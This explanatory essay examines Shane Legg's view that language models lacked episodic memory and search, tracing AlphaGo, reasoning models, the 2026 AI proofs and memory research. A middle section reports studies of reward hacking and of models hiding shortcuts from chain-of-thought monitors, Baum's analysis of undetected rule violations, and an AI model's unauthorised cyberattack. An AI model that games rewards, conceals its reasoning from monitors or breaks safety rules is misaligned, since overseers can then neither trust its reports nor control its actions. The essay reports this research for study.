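# Shane Legg on episodic memory and search as the missing parts of language models

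## Up to October 2023: what Legg said language models lacked

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. He helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

In the October 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Legg about how far AI still had to go. Legg named two abilities that language models lacked at the time. One was episodic memory, the memory of specific events that a person stores after a single exposure and can recall later. The other was search, which means generating possible moves, plans or answers, evaluating them, and using the results to decide what to explore next. He thought both would probably come with some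 years of research.

### Prediction, weights and the context window

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris" and the rest to thousands of others. A program picks one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that word or fragment to the text and runs the network again.

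The weights are the numbers inside the network that turn text into probabilities. Large models have many billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Each example changes the weights almost imperceptibly, but over trillions of examples they come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal about how the world works. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

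The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, changes from one use to the next. It holds the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the conversation so far. If a user writes that "blick" means a small red cup, the model can use the word correctly in its next sentence without any change to its weights, but the definition is lost when the user starts a new conversation.

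### A predictor, a search and a reward

Legg believed that next-word prediction had already solved a large part of the problem of AGI, a view that goes back to his doctoral work. His 2008 thesis tried to define intelligence mathematically, as the ability to do well across a vast range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Patel reminded him that the thesis had also proposed a test in which a system fills in words in a sample of text, which is roughly how engineers now train language models. Legg said later developments were "very aligned" with what he had written.

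The theory he had in mind was AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. The forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No real machine can run this method, because no procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

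AIXI adds a search through the agent's possible actions and a reward signal, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. It then scores each action like this:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of: probability of the outcome × (reward + value of the best next action)

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and an agent may press twice. From past records, the predictor has learned that A pays one coin with probability 0.9. B pays nothing but unlocks a drawer, and pressing A then pays five coins with probability 0.6. The search compares the expected number of coins from the four possible sequences. A then A gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, A then B gives 0.9, B then B gives 0, and B then A gives 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the agent presses B first.

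Suppose the records come from a hundred players, of whom 95 pressed A first. A pure predictor continuing a new record will write A with probability 0.95. It can forecast what follows from B, but it has no step that uses that forecast to choose between A and B.

Legg concluded that going from a superb sequence predictor to a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step". The theory supports this only in outline. AIXI searches every possible sequence of actions, which is easy with two buttons and two presses. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^470 ways to write a passage of a hundred fragments. Any practical search must ignore nearly all of them, and AIXI doesn't specify which. It also doesn't specify how accurate an approximate predictor has to be. In the example, if the true chance of winning after B were 0.3 and the predictor still estimated it at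 0.6, the search would choose the worse button.

The recipe also has no separate component for episodic memory, because AIXI bases every prediction on its entire history. A language model has only its current context window and whatever training left in its weights, so memory becomes a problem when a real predictor replaces the ideal one.

### Something missing in the middle

Legg raised memory when Patel asked what existing benchmarks failed to measure. He said people have a working memory for what has just happened and long-term knowledge in the cortex. Episodic memory sits between the two, depends on the hippocampus and learns specific things very fast. He compared the context window to working memory and the weights to the synapses of the cortex. Language models learn immediately from what is in the window and slowly during training, but he said "they miss something in the middle", where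 people have episodic memory.

His example was hearing someone's name and remembering it the next day. Suppose a user tells a model on Monday that her new colleague is called Ingrid. The model can use the name for the rest of that conversation. When she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the model no longer has the name, because the context window is empty and the weights have not changed since training. Even if an engineer ran a training step on Monday's sentence, an ordinary small step would barely change what the model predicts, whereas a person needs to hear the name only once.

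Users can paste an earlier conversation into a model's context window. Legg regarded this as a workaround, saying that developers kept making the windows longer "to sort of compensate". He also connected the lack of episodic memory to sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. Episodic memory is one of the things that make people sample-efficient. He did not accept Patel's suggestion that the need for trillions of training examples might be a fatal flaw.

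Patel then asked whether more scale would fix the problem or whether it needed a specific solution. Legg expected the solution to be "architectural in nature", because existing designs lacked the necessary part. He said that learning a specific fact quickly and learning deep generalities slowly are different optimisation problems, in tension with each other.

A running average shows where the tension comes from. Let a system update its estimate with each observation by the rule

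new estimate = old estimate + η × (observation − old estimate)

With η at 0.001, the estimate settles close to the long-run average, and one striking event moves it only a thousandth of the way towards that event. With η at 1, the estimate matches the latest event exactly and keeps nothing from earlier ones. No single setting gives both results, but two estimates, one fast and one slow, easily can. Training a network is far more complicated than this, and Legg allowed that one system might conceivably manage both kinds of learning. He thought separate mechanisms made more sense, and took the brain's division of labour as a hint.

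He still held this view two years later. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he suggested that new information might first go into a retrieval system, "episodic memory, if you like", and later be trained into the underlying model. That would take algorithmic and architectural changes as well as more data.

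### Blending and searching

The case for search came from a different part of the 2023 conversation. Patel brought up *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which singles out search and learning as the two methods that benefit from ever more computing power. Language models seemed to cover learning, which raised the question of whether they also needed search.

Legg thought language models needed search to be truly creative. He cited Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol. Legg said the move did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's data. The program identified it as unlikely but plausible, then found by searching ahead that it was very good. Language models, by contrast, were "mimicking the data". They could blend what they had seen, such as by retelling Harry Potter as a Kanye West rap, and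 the result might be new. Legg did not count that as true creativity, which in his view means searching a space of possibilities for "hidden gems". He did not expect systems to go truly beyond their training data until they had powerful search.

Legg's claim is that real novelty requires search, which one example cannot establish. Move 37 shows that search can find something the data do not contain, but it leaves open whether another method could. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can tell good play from bad. Legg did not explain how a language model would judge a candidate theory or poem. The line between blending and real novelty is also vague, since many human discoveries combine known ideas. The claim is easiest to test in fields such as mathematics, where an outsider can check that a result is both correct and new.

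### System 2 and the choice of values

When Patel turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values people want them to have, Legg used the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2. Legg said that sampling from a language model is like System 1, with the model "blurting out the first thing". He said a person facing a hard ethical decision does better to calm down, list the options, work out what would follow from each, and judge those consequences against some set of values. He wanted AI systems to do the same before they act.

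He contrasted this with the usual safety training of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, replaces many of those ratings with a model's own judgements of whether answers follow written principles. Legg granted that such methods help, but saw them as repairs to System 1. He did not expect the result to be very robust, because a model can say an enormous range of things and the training adjusts its behaviour at many separate points in that range.

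Legg's argument about ethical decisions resembles his argument about search, since both involve evaluating several options. But he made the two arguments separately, and they concern different abilities, so a model could become good at either without the other. Creativity requires searching a large space for an improbable success. An ethical decision may involve three options that anyone could list, and the difficulty is in judging them well.

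A post on the forum LessWrong, *Shane Legg interview on alignment*, welcomed this as closer to a concrete alignment proposal than anything its author had heard from OpenAI or Anthropic. Patel objected that people usually worry about a system that understands the effects of its actions very well but cares about the wrong ones. Better deliberation does not fix that, because prediction and search serve whatever values the agent has. With the two-button machine, if the agent counts opening the drawer as a theft that costs ten coins, the same forecasts and the same search will make it press A.

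Legg replied that the system needs a good understanding of the world and of ethics, and that people have to tell it which values to follow. Patel asked how anyone could be sure that a superhuman system would keep those values. Legg said it should, because a system that consistently acts on its values will not do things that undermine them. That argument, if true, applies equally to a system with bad values. So Patel asked how the system would acquire the right ones, and Legg conceded, "Yeah, that's the challenge."

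Legg said that developers should train the system on ethics until it understands the subject as well as a very good ethicist, and that society, rather than engineers, should decide which ethics it applies. Patel pointed out that a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, so understanding ethics does not determine which ethics it will follow. Legg replied that people must specify the principles and then check that the system keeps to them. Patel also asked whether rewarding a model whenever it seems to be behaving well might train it to deceive its developers. Legg agreed that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects", and thought it more robust to check the model's reasoning process, both before release and continually afterwards.

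Legg (2023) soon named the idea in *System Two Safety*, a short talk from that December. He listed three things any safe AGI must have: a good model of the world, robust reasoning, and a clear specification of the values it should follow. He thought fairly normal human values would not be too hard to specify, because the model has already learned them as a common pattern and developers only have to point to that pattern. With all three, a loop of deliberation around the model would choose the most ethical action at least as well as a competent person. He then invited the audience to tell him why this was a terrible idea. Patel's objection still applies, because pointing a model towards a set of values does not guarantee that training will make it act on them.

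By the 2025 Google DeepMind interview, Legg was treating System 2 safety as more or less the same as monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He said that a simple rule against lying fails when a lie would save someone's life, and that a model that reasons can see this. Such a model might in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently. He added that this depends on someone checking that the reasoning accurately reflects what the system is trying to do.

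### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Most of the evidence on that condition is recent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper Legg co-wrote with researchers from several laboratories, describes reading models' reasoning as promising but imperfect, because some misbehaviour goes undetected. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that watching the reasoning is useful in practice because it can work far better than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

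The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model cannot solve hard problems without it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain how this argument changed minds at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Earlier studies had found that written reasoning was often unfaithful, meaning that it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. According to Shah and Farquhar, this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything. When a task takes a long chain of steps, the model has to write down its intermediate results. Shah and Farquhar's team tested the idea and found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the reasoning to succeed.

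As they point out, the argument shows only that the relevant information must be in the text, not that a human reader can understand it. Models write readable reasoning largely because they learned from human language, and further training can make that reasoning less readable. Monitoring may fail even while the reasoning is still readable. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that this can happen when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

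Google published a clear example of training that damages the evidence, involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

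Anyone who counted only the model's mentions of its shortcuts would have thought it was improving. This complicates Legg's proposal, because if reviewers read a model's ethical reasoning and training penalises whatever they dislike, the model may learn to leave those parts out. Reviewers can still read the reasoning to catch problems, but it becomes less useful for this each time they train against what they find. Even at the end of Google's run, however, the model openly mentioned well over half of its shortcuts.

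Changes in design could do more harm than any penalty. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeated a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. The more a network can work out internally before it writes anything, the weaker the argument from necessity becomes. Shah and Farquhar describe a measure of this internal capacity, called opaque serial depth, and say their team is preparing for the possible loss of readable reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute has been tracking the properties that make models monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from its tests of unreleased models that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

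Even perfectly readable reasoning would leave Patel's question open, and Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a reason to take it seriously. Baum starts from the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack against safety instructions that it appeared to understand, and explains it by the incentives of training. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it finishes a job by breaking a safety rule, but at most 6 if it follows the rules, and loses 20 points if a monitor catches a violation. With a 10% chance of detection, breaking the rule is worth an average of 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points, so training favours it. The monitor has to catch more than one violation in five before following the rules scores higher, and an agent that gets better at evasion can lower the detection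 rate again.

Under such incentives, a model can understand a rule and treat it as an obstacle. Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning, even when the reward does not directly score the reasoning. A reviewer might then read an ethical analysis that looks sincere but reaches the conclusion that earns the reward. The paper analyses incentives, so it shows what training can favour but not how often this happens in practice. It is relevant to the weakest part of Legg's answer, the step from understanding good values to acting on them.

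### The claims as later events can test them

Near the end of the 2023 interview, Patel summed up the missing pieces as episodic memory and System 2 thinking, and asked whether they were related. Legg called them "fairly separate", though he said a person can use episodic memory to pick up a new way of thinking quickly. He did not mention search in AlphaGo's sense in that answer. He then added that the models were also weak on facts. His remark that he saw no "big blockers" was about memory, factual errors and video, and came before anyone had mentioned search. Later, when Patel asked what might prevent AGI by 2028, Legg said more broadly that all the problems looked likely to be solvable with a number of years of research.

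In a form that evidence can count for or against, his claims are these:

- Language models lack a memory between the window and the weights. A model would have one if it met a fact once during use, lost the text from its window, and could still recall and apply the fact days later. A longer window does not count, since Legg already regarded that as compensation.
- The remedy needs a change of architecture. He would be wrong if larger models of the 2023 design came to remember this way through scale alone. A separate store for fast learning would support him, particularly if its contents later passed into the weights.
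- Going truly beyond the training data requires powerful search. One clear discovery by a system that did no search, either in training or in use, would refute this. A discovery by a system that tried and evaluated many candidates would fit the claim without proving it.
- Ethical decisions need deliberation that people can check. Models that reason before they act should behave better, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, than models that answer at once, and reviewers should be able to tell from the reasoning why.
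- Memory and deliberation are largely separate problems, and a number of years of research will probably solve both. Progress on one should then be possible while the other stands still, and a gap that stayed open after years of well-funded work would count against his optimism.

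## Search from AlphaGo to the AI mathematics of 2026

AlphaGo was Legg's example of a program that found something its training data did not contain. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo's two neural networks as a policy network, which selects moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. Engineers trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself.

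The policy network resembles a language model. It gives every legal move a probability, and a program could play the most likely one. AlphaGo instead used those probabilities to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game as branches.

### How the tree search works

Before each move, AlphaGo repeats four steps many times:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest selection score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
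2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree, and the policy network gives each move available there a probability.
3. **Evaluate.** The value network estimates the chance of winning from the new position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played from there to the end.
4. **Back up.** It updates the average value and the visit count of every move on the path that led there.

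When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The selection score is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move over the visits so far, and P is its prior probability from the policy network. N counts all visits to the position, n counts the visits to this particular move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the program visits a move more often.

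Suppose c is 2 and there are two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.60 and a steady value of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.01, and its value counts as 0 because the program has not tried it. After 100 visits, all to A, A scores about 0.62 and B scores 0.20. But B's score grows with √N, and after about 740 visits both moves score about 0.54, so the program tries B.

If that visit returns 0.70, B's score rises to about 0.97 and the search switches to B. If later visits also return about 0.70, B stays ahead, and about 740 visits later it becomes the move AlphaGo will play. If the first visit had returned 0.30, the search would have tried B once more before returning to A.

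Move 37 was an extreme case of B. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0, recalls on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing it. With that prior, the search in the example above would not try B until after more than six million visits, though a program that gives untried moves a higher starting value would try it much sooner. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but according to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

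In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured how much search contributes to the strength of AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search had 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Without search, AlphaGo Zero would have been weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

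AlphaGo Zero's training also relied heavily on search. Its network learned to predict the moves that the search had selected, which made the next search stronger. This makes it hard to measure what a network can do "without search", since some of its skill may come from earlier searches.

### Grandmaster chess without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without explicit search. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, value every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single copy of the engine 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the values. During a game, the network rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one,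 without examining the opponent's replies.

It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the positions were in its training data. Its rating against other programs was lower, at 2299, while the Stockfish setting that had supplied its training values reached 2713. In a separate tournament between programs, adding search raised the rating of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, from 1992 with its value network alone to 2470.

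A player can therefore be very strong without searching during the game, but this one learned from a teacher that searched. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The network also remained weaker than its teacher, so the experiment does not show a system surpassing its data without search.

### Language models that propose programs

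In chess and Go, the rules determine the legal moves and the winner. In December 2023, two months after Legg's interview, Google DeepMind showed how to set up a similar search with a language model by having it write programs that could be scored automatically. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes the system, FunSearch. The model receives a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one. An evaluator then runs the new program and scores its output. The system stores high-scoring programs in a database, draws the next examples from it, and repeats the loop about a million times.

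One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest number of points one can choose from a grid so that no three lie on a line. For a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each, the largest set mathematicians had found contained 496 points. FunSearch found a program that constructs a set of 512. Anyone can check such a set, and the model could not have copied it from its training data because nobody had found one that large.

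AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, used stronger models to apply the same loop to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, based on a 1969 algorithm, needed 49. Its developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on that result on about 20%.

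They also ran a version that repeatedly prompted the model to improve the original program and never built on its own successes. It did clearly worse on the problems they tested. This is better evidence for Legg's view than any single discovery, because the comparison keeps the model and the scoring and removes only the feedback from earlier attempts. However, both systems need a problem whose solutions a computer can score, and most questions in science or ethics can't be scored that way.

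### Is a chain of thought a search?

OpenAI took another route with o1, released in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought before answering. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, and it solved 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

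The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes training a model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew longer and began to include checking its work and starting over. The researchers also tried tree search in the style of AlphaGo, but it did not work well. Text offers vastly more continuations than chess, so they limited the branches at each point, which left the search stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a value network to judge half-finished solutions. Tree search could help when the model was answering a question, but using it during training did not produce the repeated improvement seen in AlphaGo Zero.

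Whether these models search depends on the definition. In the broad sense, a model searches when it generates candidates, evaluates them, and uses each result to choose the next. For example, a model looking for two numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91 may write that 10 and 10 give 100, which is too high, that 5 and 15 give 75, which is too low, and that 7 and 13 give 91. By this definition, language models acquired search within a year of Legg's interview.

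In a narrower sense, "search" refers only to systems like AlphaGo, in which a separate procedure keeps track of the alternatives. AlphaGo's selection score guarantees that it will eventually return to a neglected move. A chain of thought has no such guarantee because the same network proposes and evaluates ideas, so it may pursue a bad idea to the end or abandon a good one after an arithmetic mistake. But a chain of thought is more flexible because it can invent new kinds of steps, while AlphaGo must choose from a fixed list of moves.

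Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search. It has a model make many attempts, checks them, and makes the successful ones more likely in future. This search is spread over weeks, and its results are stored in the model's weights.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about how much models can discover through this training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after it, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

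The method can show when training raises a model's average score but shrinks the range of problems it can solve. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. Training may raise the success rate on most problems to 90% but eliminate the unusual approach that this one needed. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' reasoning already lay within what the original models could produce, but that training on a stronger model's output could add new patterns.

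Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some tasks that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems narrowed, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The question was still disputed in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that training can produce new abilities.

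Part of the disagreement comes from differences in tasks and length of training, and another part may be impossible to settle by sampling. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, which would make it look as if it lacked the ability.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result is less damaging to reinforcement learning than it sounds. AlphaGo's policy network could also produce Move 37, at odds of one in ten thousand. Legg wanted search to find very unlikely options and recognise the good ones. The stronger objection is that, in Yue and colleagues' data, training sometimes discards rare options, whereas AlphaGo's selection score keeps them under consideration.

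### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that the equations for fluid motion can develop, in finite time, a singularity, a point where smooth motion breaks down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

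Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion word fragments on this problem. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI put the number of agents at 10,000, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). An effort on this scale looks like powerful search in Legg's sense, however the agents divided the work.

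A month later OpenAI released 372 more results, which are a more interesting test. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put that very roughly at 1 to 20 million word fragments. On those figures, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as much.

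Leech and colleagues also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly one in eleven. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the research group Epoch AI, has complained that AI companies announce their successes and not their failures, and this figure counts both. Selection is still a concern, since the famous problems AI solves may be ones that happen to suit it. The best answer to this concern is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

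A person contributed more to that proof, which was announced in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge therefore did some of the search himself.

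These proofs were part of a wider trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The October release suggests that the search involved more than trying huge numbers of cases. A program that did only that should be best at finding counterexamples, since one case is enough to disprove a general claim, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%.

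These systems seem to do more than reproduce their training data, because published mathematics contained no solutions to these problems. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear than the others, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and Willison quotes its admission that it cannot rule out having improved its models with de-identified data from the pair's use. The company adds that its agents never saw the pair's work and that the proofs differ significantly.

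Legg's distinction between blending and true creativity has held up less well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's October proofs. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues discuss a result from the same release that went part of the way to the Riemann hypothesis, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. These discoveries are also blends of known ideas. Some AI results have also given people new tools. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture in May 2026, and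 that human researchers adapted the proof a week later to disprove another.

Whether the discoveries needed search depends on how search is defined. If it means a separate procedure that keeps track of alternatives, the October results are strong evidence against Legg's claim, since one agent with one prompt apparently worked without such a procedure. If trying and checking ideas in a chain of thought is enough, the results are consistent with his claim, because an agent that writes millions of word fragments can do plenty of both. But this definition makes the claim much harder to refute, since almost any long piece of reasoning counts as search.

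A direct test would be to give the same model the same 4,000 problems and have it write each proof immediately, without reasoning first. A good success rate would be evidence against Legg's claim even on the broad reading, although his defenders could still point to the search done during training.

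## Attempts to give language models a lasting memory, 2023 to 2026

Legg's comparison with the brain draws on the theory of complementary learning systems, which the psychologist James McClelland published with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly in 1995. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, updated the theory in 2016 with McClelland and Dharshan Kumaran. According to the theory, the brain later replays events that the hippocampus recorded, so the cortex, which learns more slowly, can learn from them alongside other experiences.

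### Why the brain might need two systems

The original argument for two systems was that training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989, when researchers showed the effect in networks trained on one task after another.

A tiny network could judge whether an animal can fly by adding up weights. A robin activates the weights for "bird" and "robin", each 0.5, and its score of 1 means it flies. The weight for "penguin" starts at 0, so a penguin scores 0.5. Training on penguins alone until they score 0 lowers "bird" and "penguin" by 0.25 each, which leaves the robin at 0.75. Similar training on ostriches and then kiwis lowers the robin's score to 0.56. If training alternates between robins and penguins instead, the weights settle at 1/3 for "bird", 2/3 for "robin" and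 −1/3 for "penguin", so robins correctly score 1 and penguins 0. Replay allows this mixing because the hippocampus keeps the new event available while the cortex learns.

Large language models forget earlier training less than the small networks of early studies did. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers train them in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased the one before. In larger networks, training on one subject also interferes less with what was learned about others. According to the essay, cumulative learning is a bigger weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not build on earlier learning as reliably.

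### What trained weights miss

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give another reason for an episodic store. Latent learning means picking up information that has no use now but may help with a later task. In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. Later, when they were hungry, they rushed to where the food was.

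The researchers, who included McClelland, tested whether neural networks do the same. They trained one on 20,000 facts of the form "X contains Y" and on the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The network could recall facts in the direction it had learned and reverse a fact that was in its context window. But it scored close to zero when it had to produce the 200 missing reversals from its weights.

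The researchers then trained and tested a version with retrieval, in which a program placed a relevant training document in the context window along with some irrelevant ones. This version did very well on the missing reversals, but only when some of its training documents contained a fact and its reversal together. Without those documents, it scored about 12%.

In a maze experiment, agents learned to find 15 objects and often passed five others that were never their goal. Retrieval helped them find those five, though they still did much worse than on the 15 they had trained on.

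These results support Legg's view that slow learning needs a memory for specific events alongside it. But the researchers used what they call an oracle, a program given the relevant documents in advance, whereas a practical memory has to identify them without that help.

### Keeping everything in the window

Suppose a user tells a language model on Monday that her son is allergic to nuts. On Friday she asks it for a recipe for his birthday cake.

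The simplest solution is to keep the whole week's conversation in the context window. The attention mechanism compares each word fragment with the earlier ones, so the model can connect Tom's cake with Monday's remark. Nobody has to decide on Monday what will matter later.

The computation required rises quickly with length. Processing 500,000 fragments from scratch takes about 25 times as many comparisons as processing 100,000. Storing intermediate results avoids repeating most of that work, but the model must still compare each new fragment with everything before it.

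At 200,000 fragments a day, a window of a million fills up in five days. The software may then replace older text with a summary, which can easily leave out one remark about nuts. Models can also make poor use of text that is still in the window. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that models with their full history relied too much on recent tasks and too little on relevant older ones.

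### Notes and retrieval

Another option is to store the allergy outside the network. In a typical retrieval system, a program converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On Friday it converts the user's request the same way and puts the closest passages into the window. This takes little computation because the model reads only a few passages, but the program may miss the right one. A request for a cake recipe may be closer to last month's conversation about baking than to a remark about Tom's doctor.

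Models can also write notes for themselves, and some already did when Legg spoke to Patel. That month, *CLIN* (2023) described an agent that improved at tasks in a simulated science environment by keeping written notes, with no change to its weights. On repeated attempts at the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that wrote down reflections on its mistakes, by 23 points.

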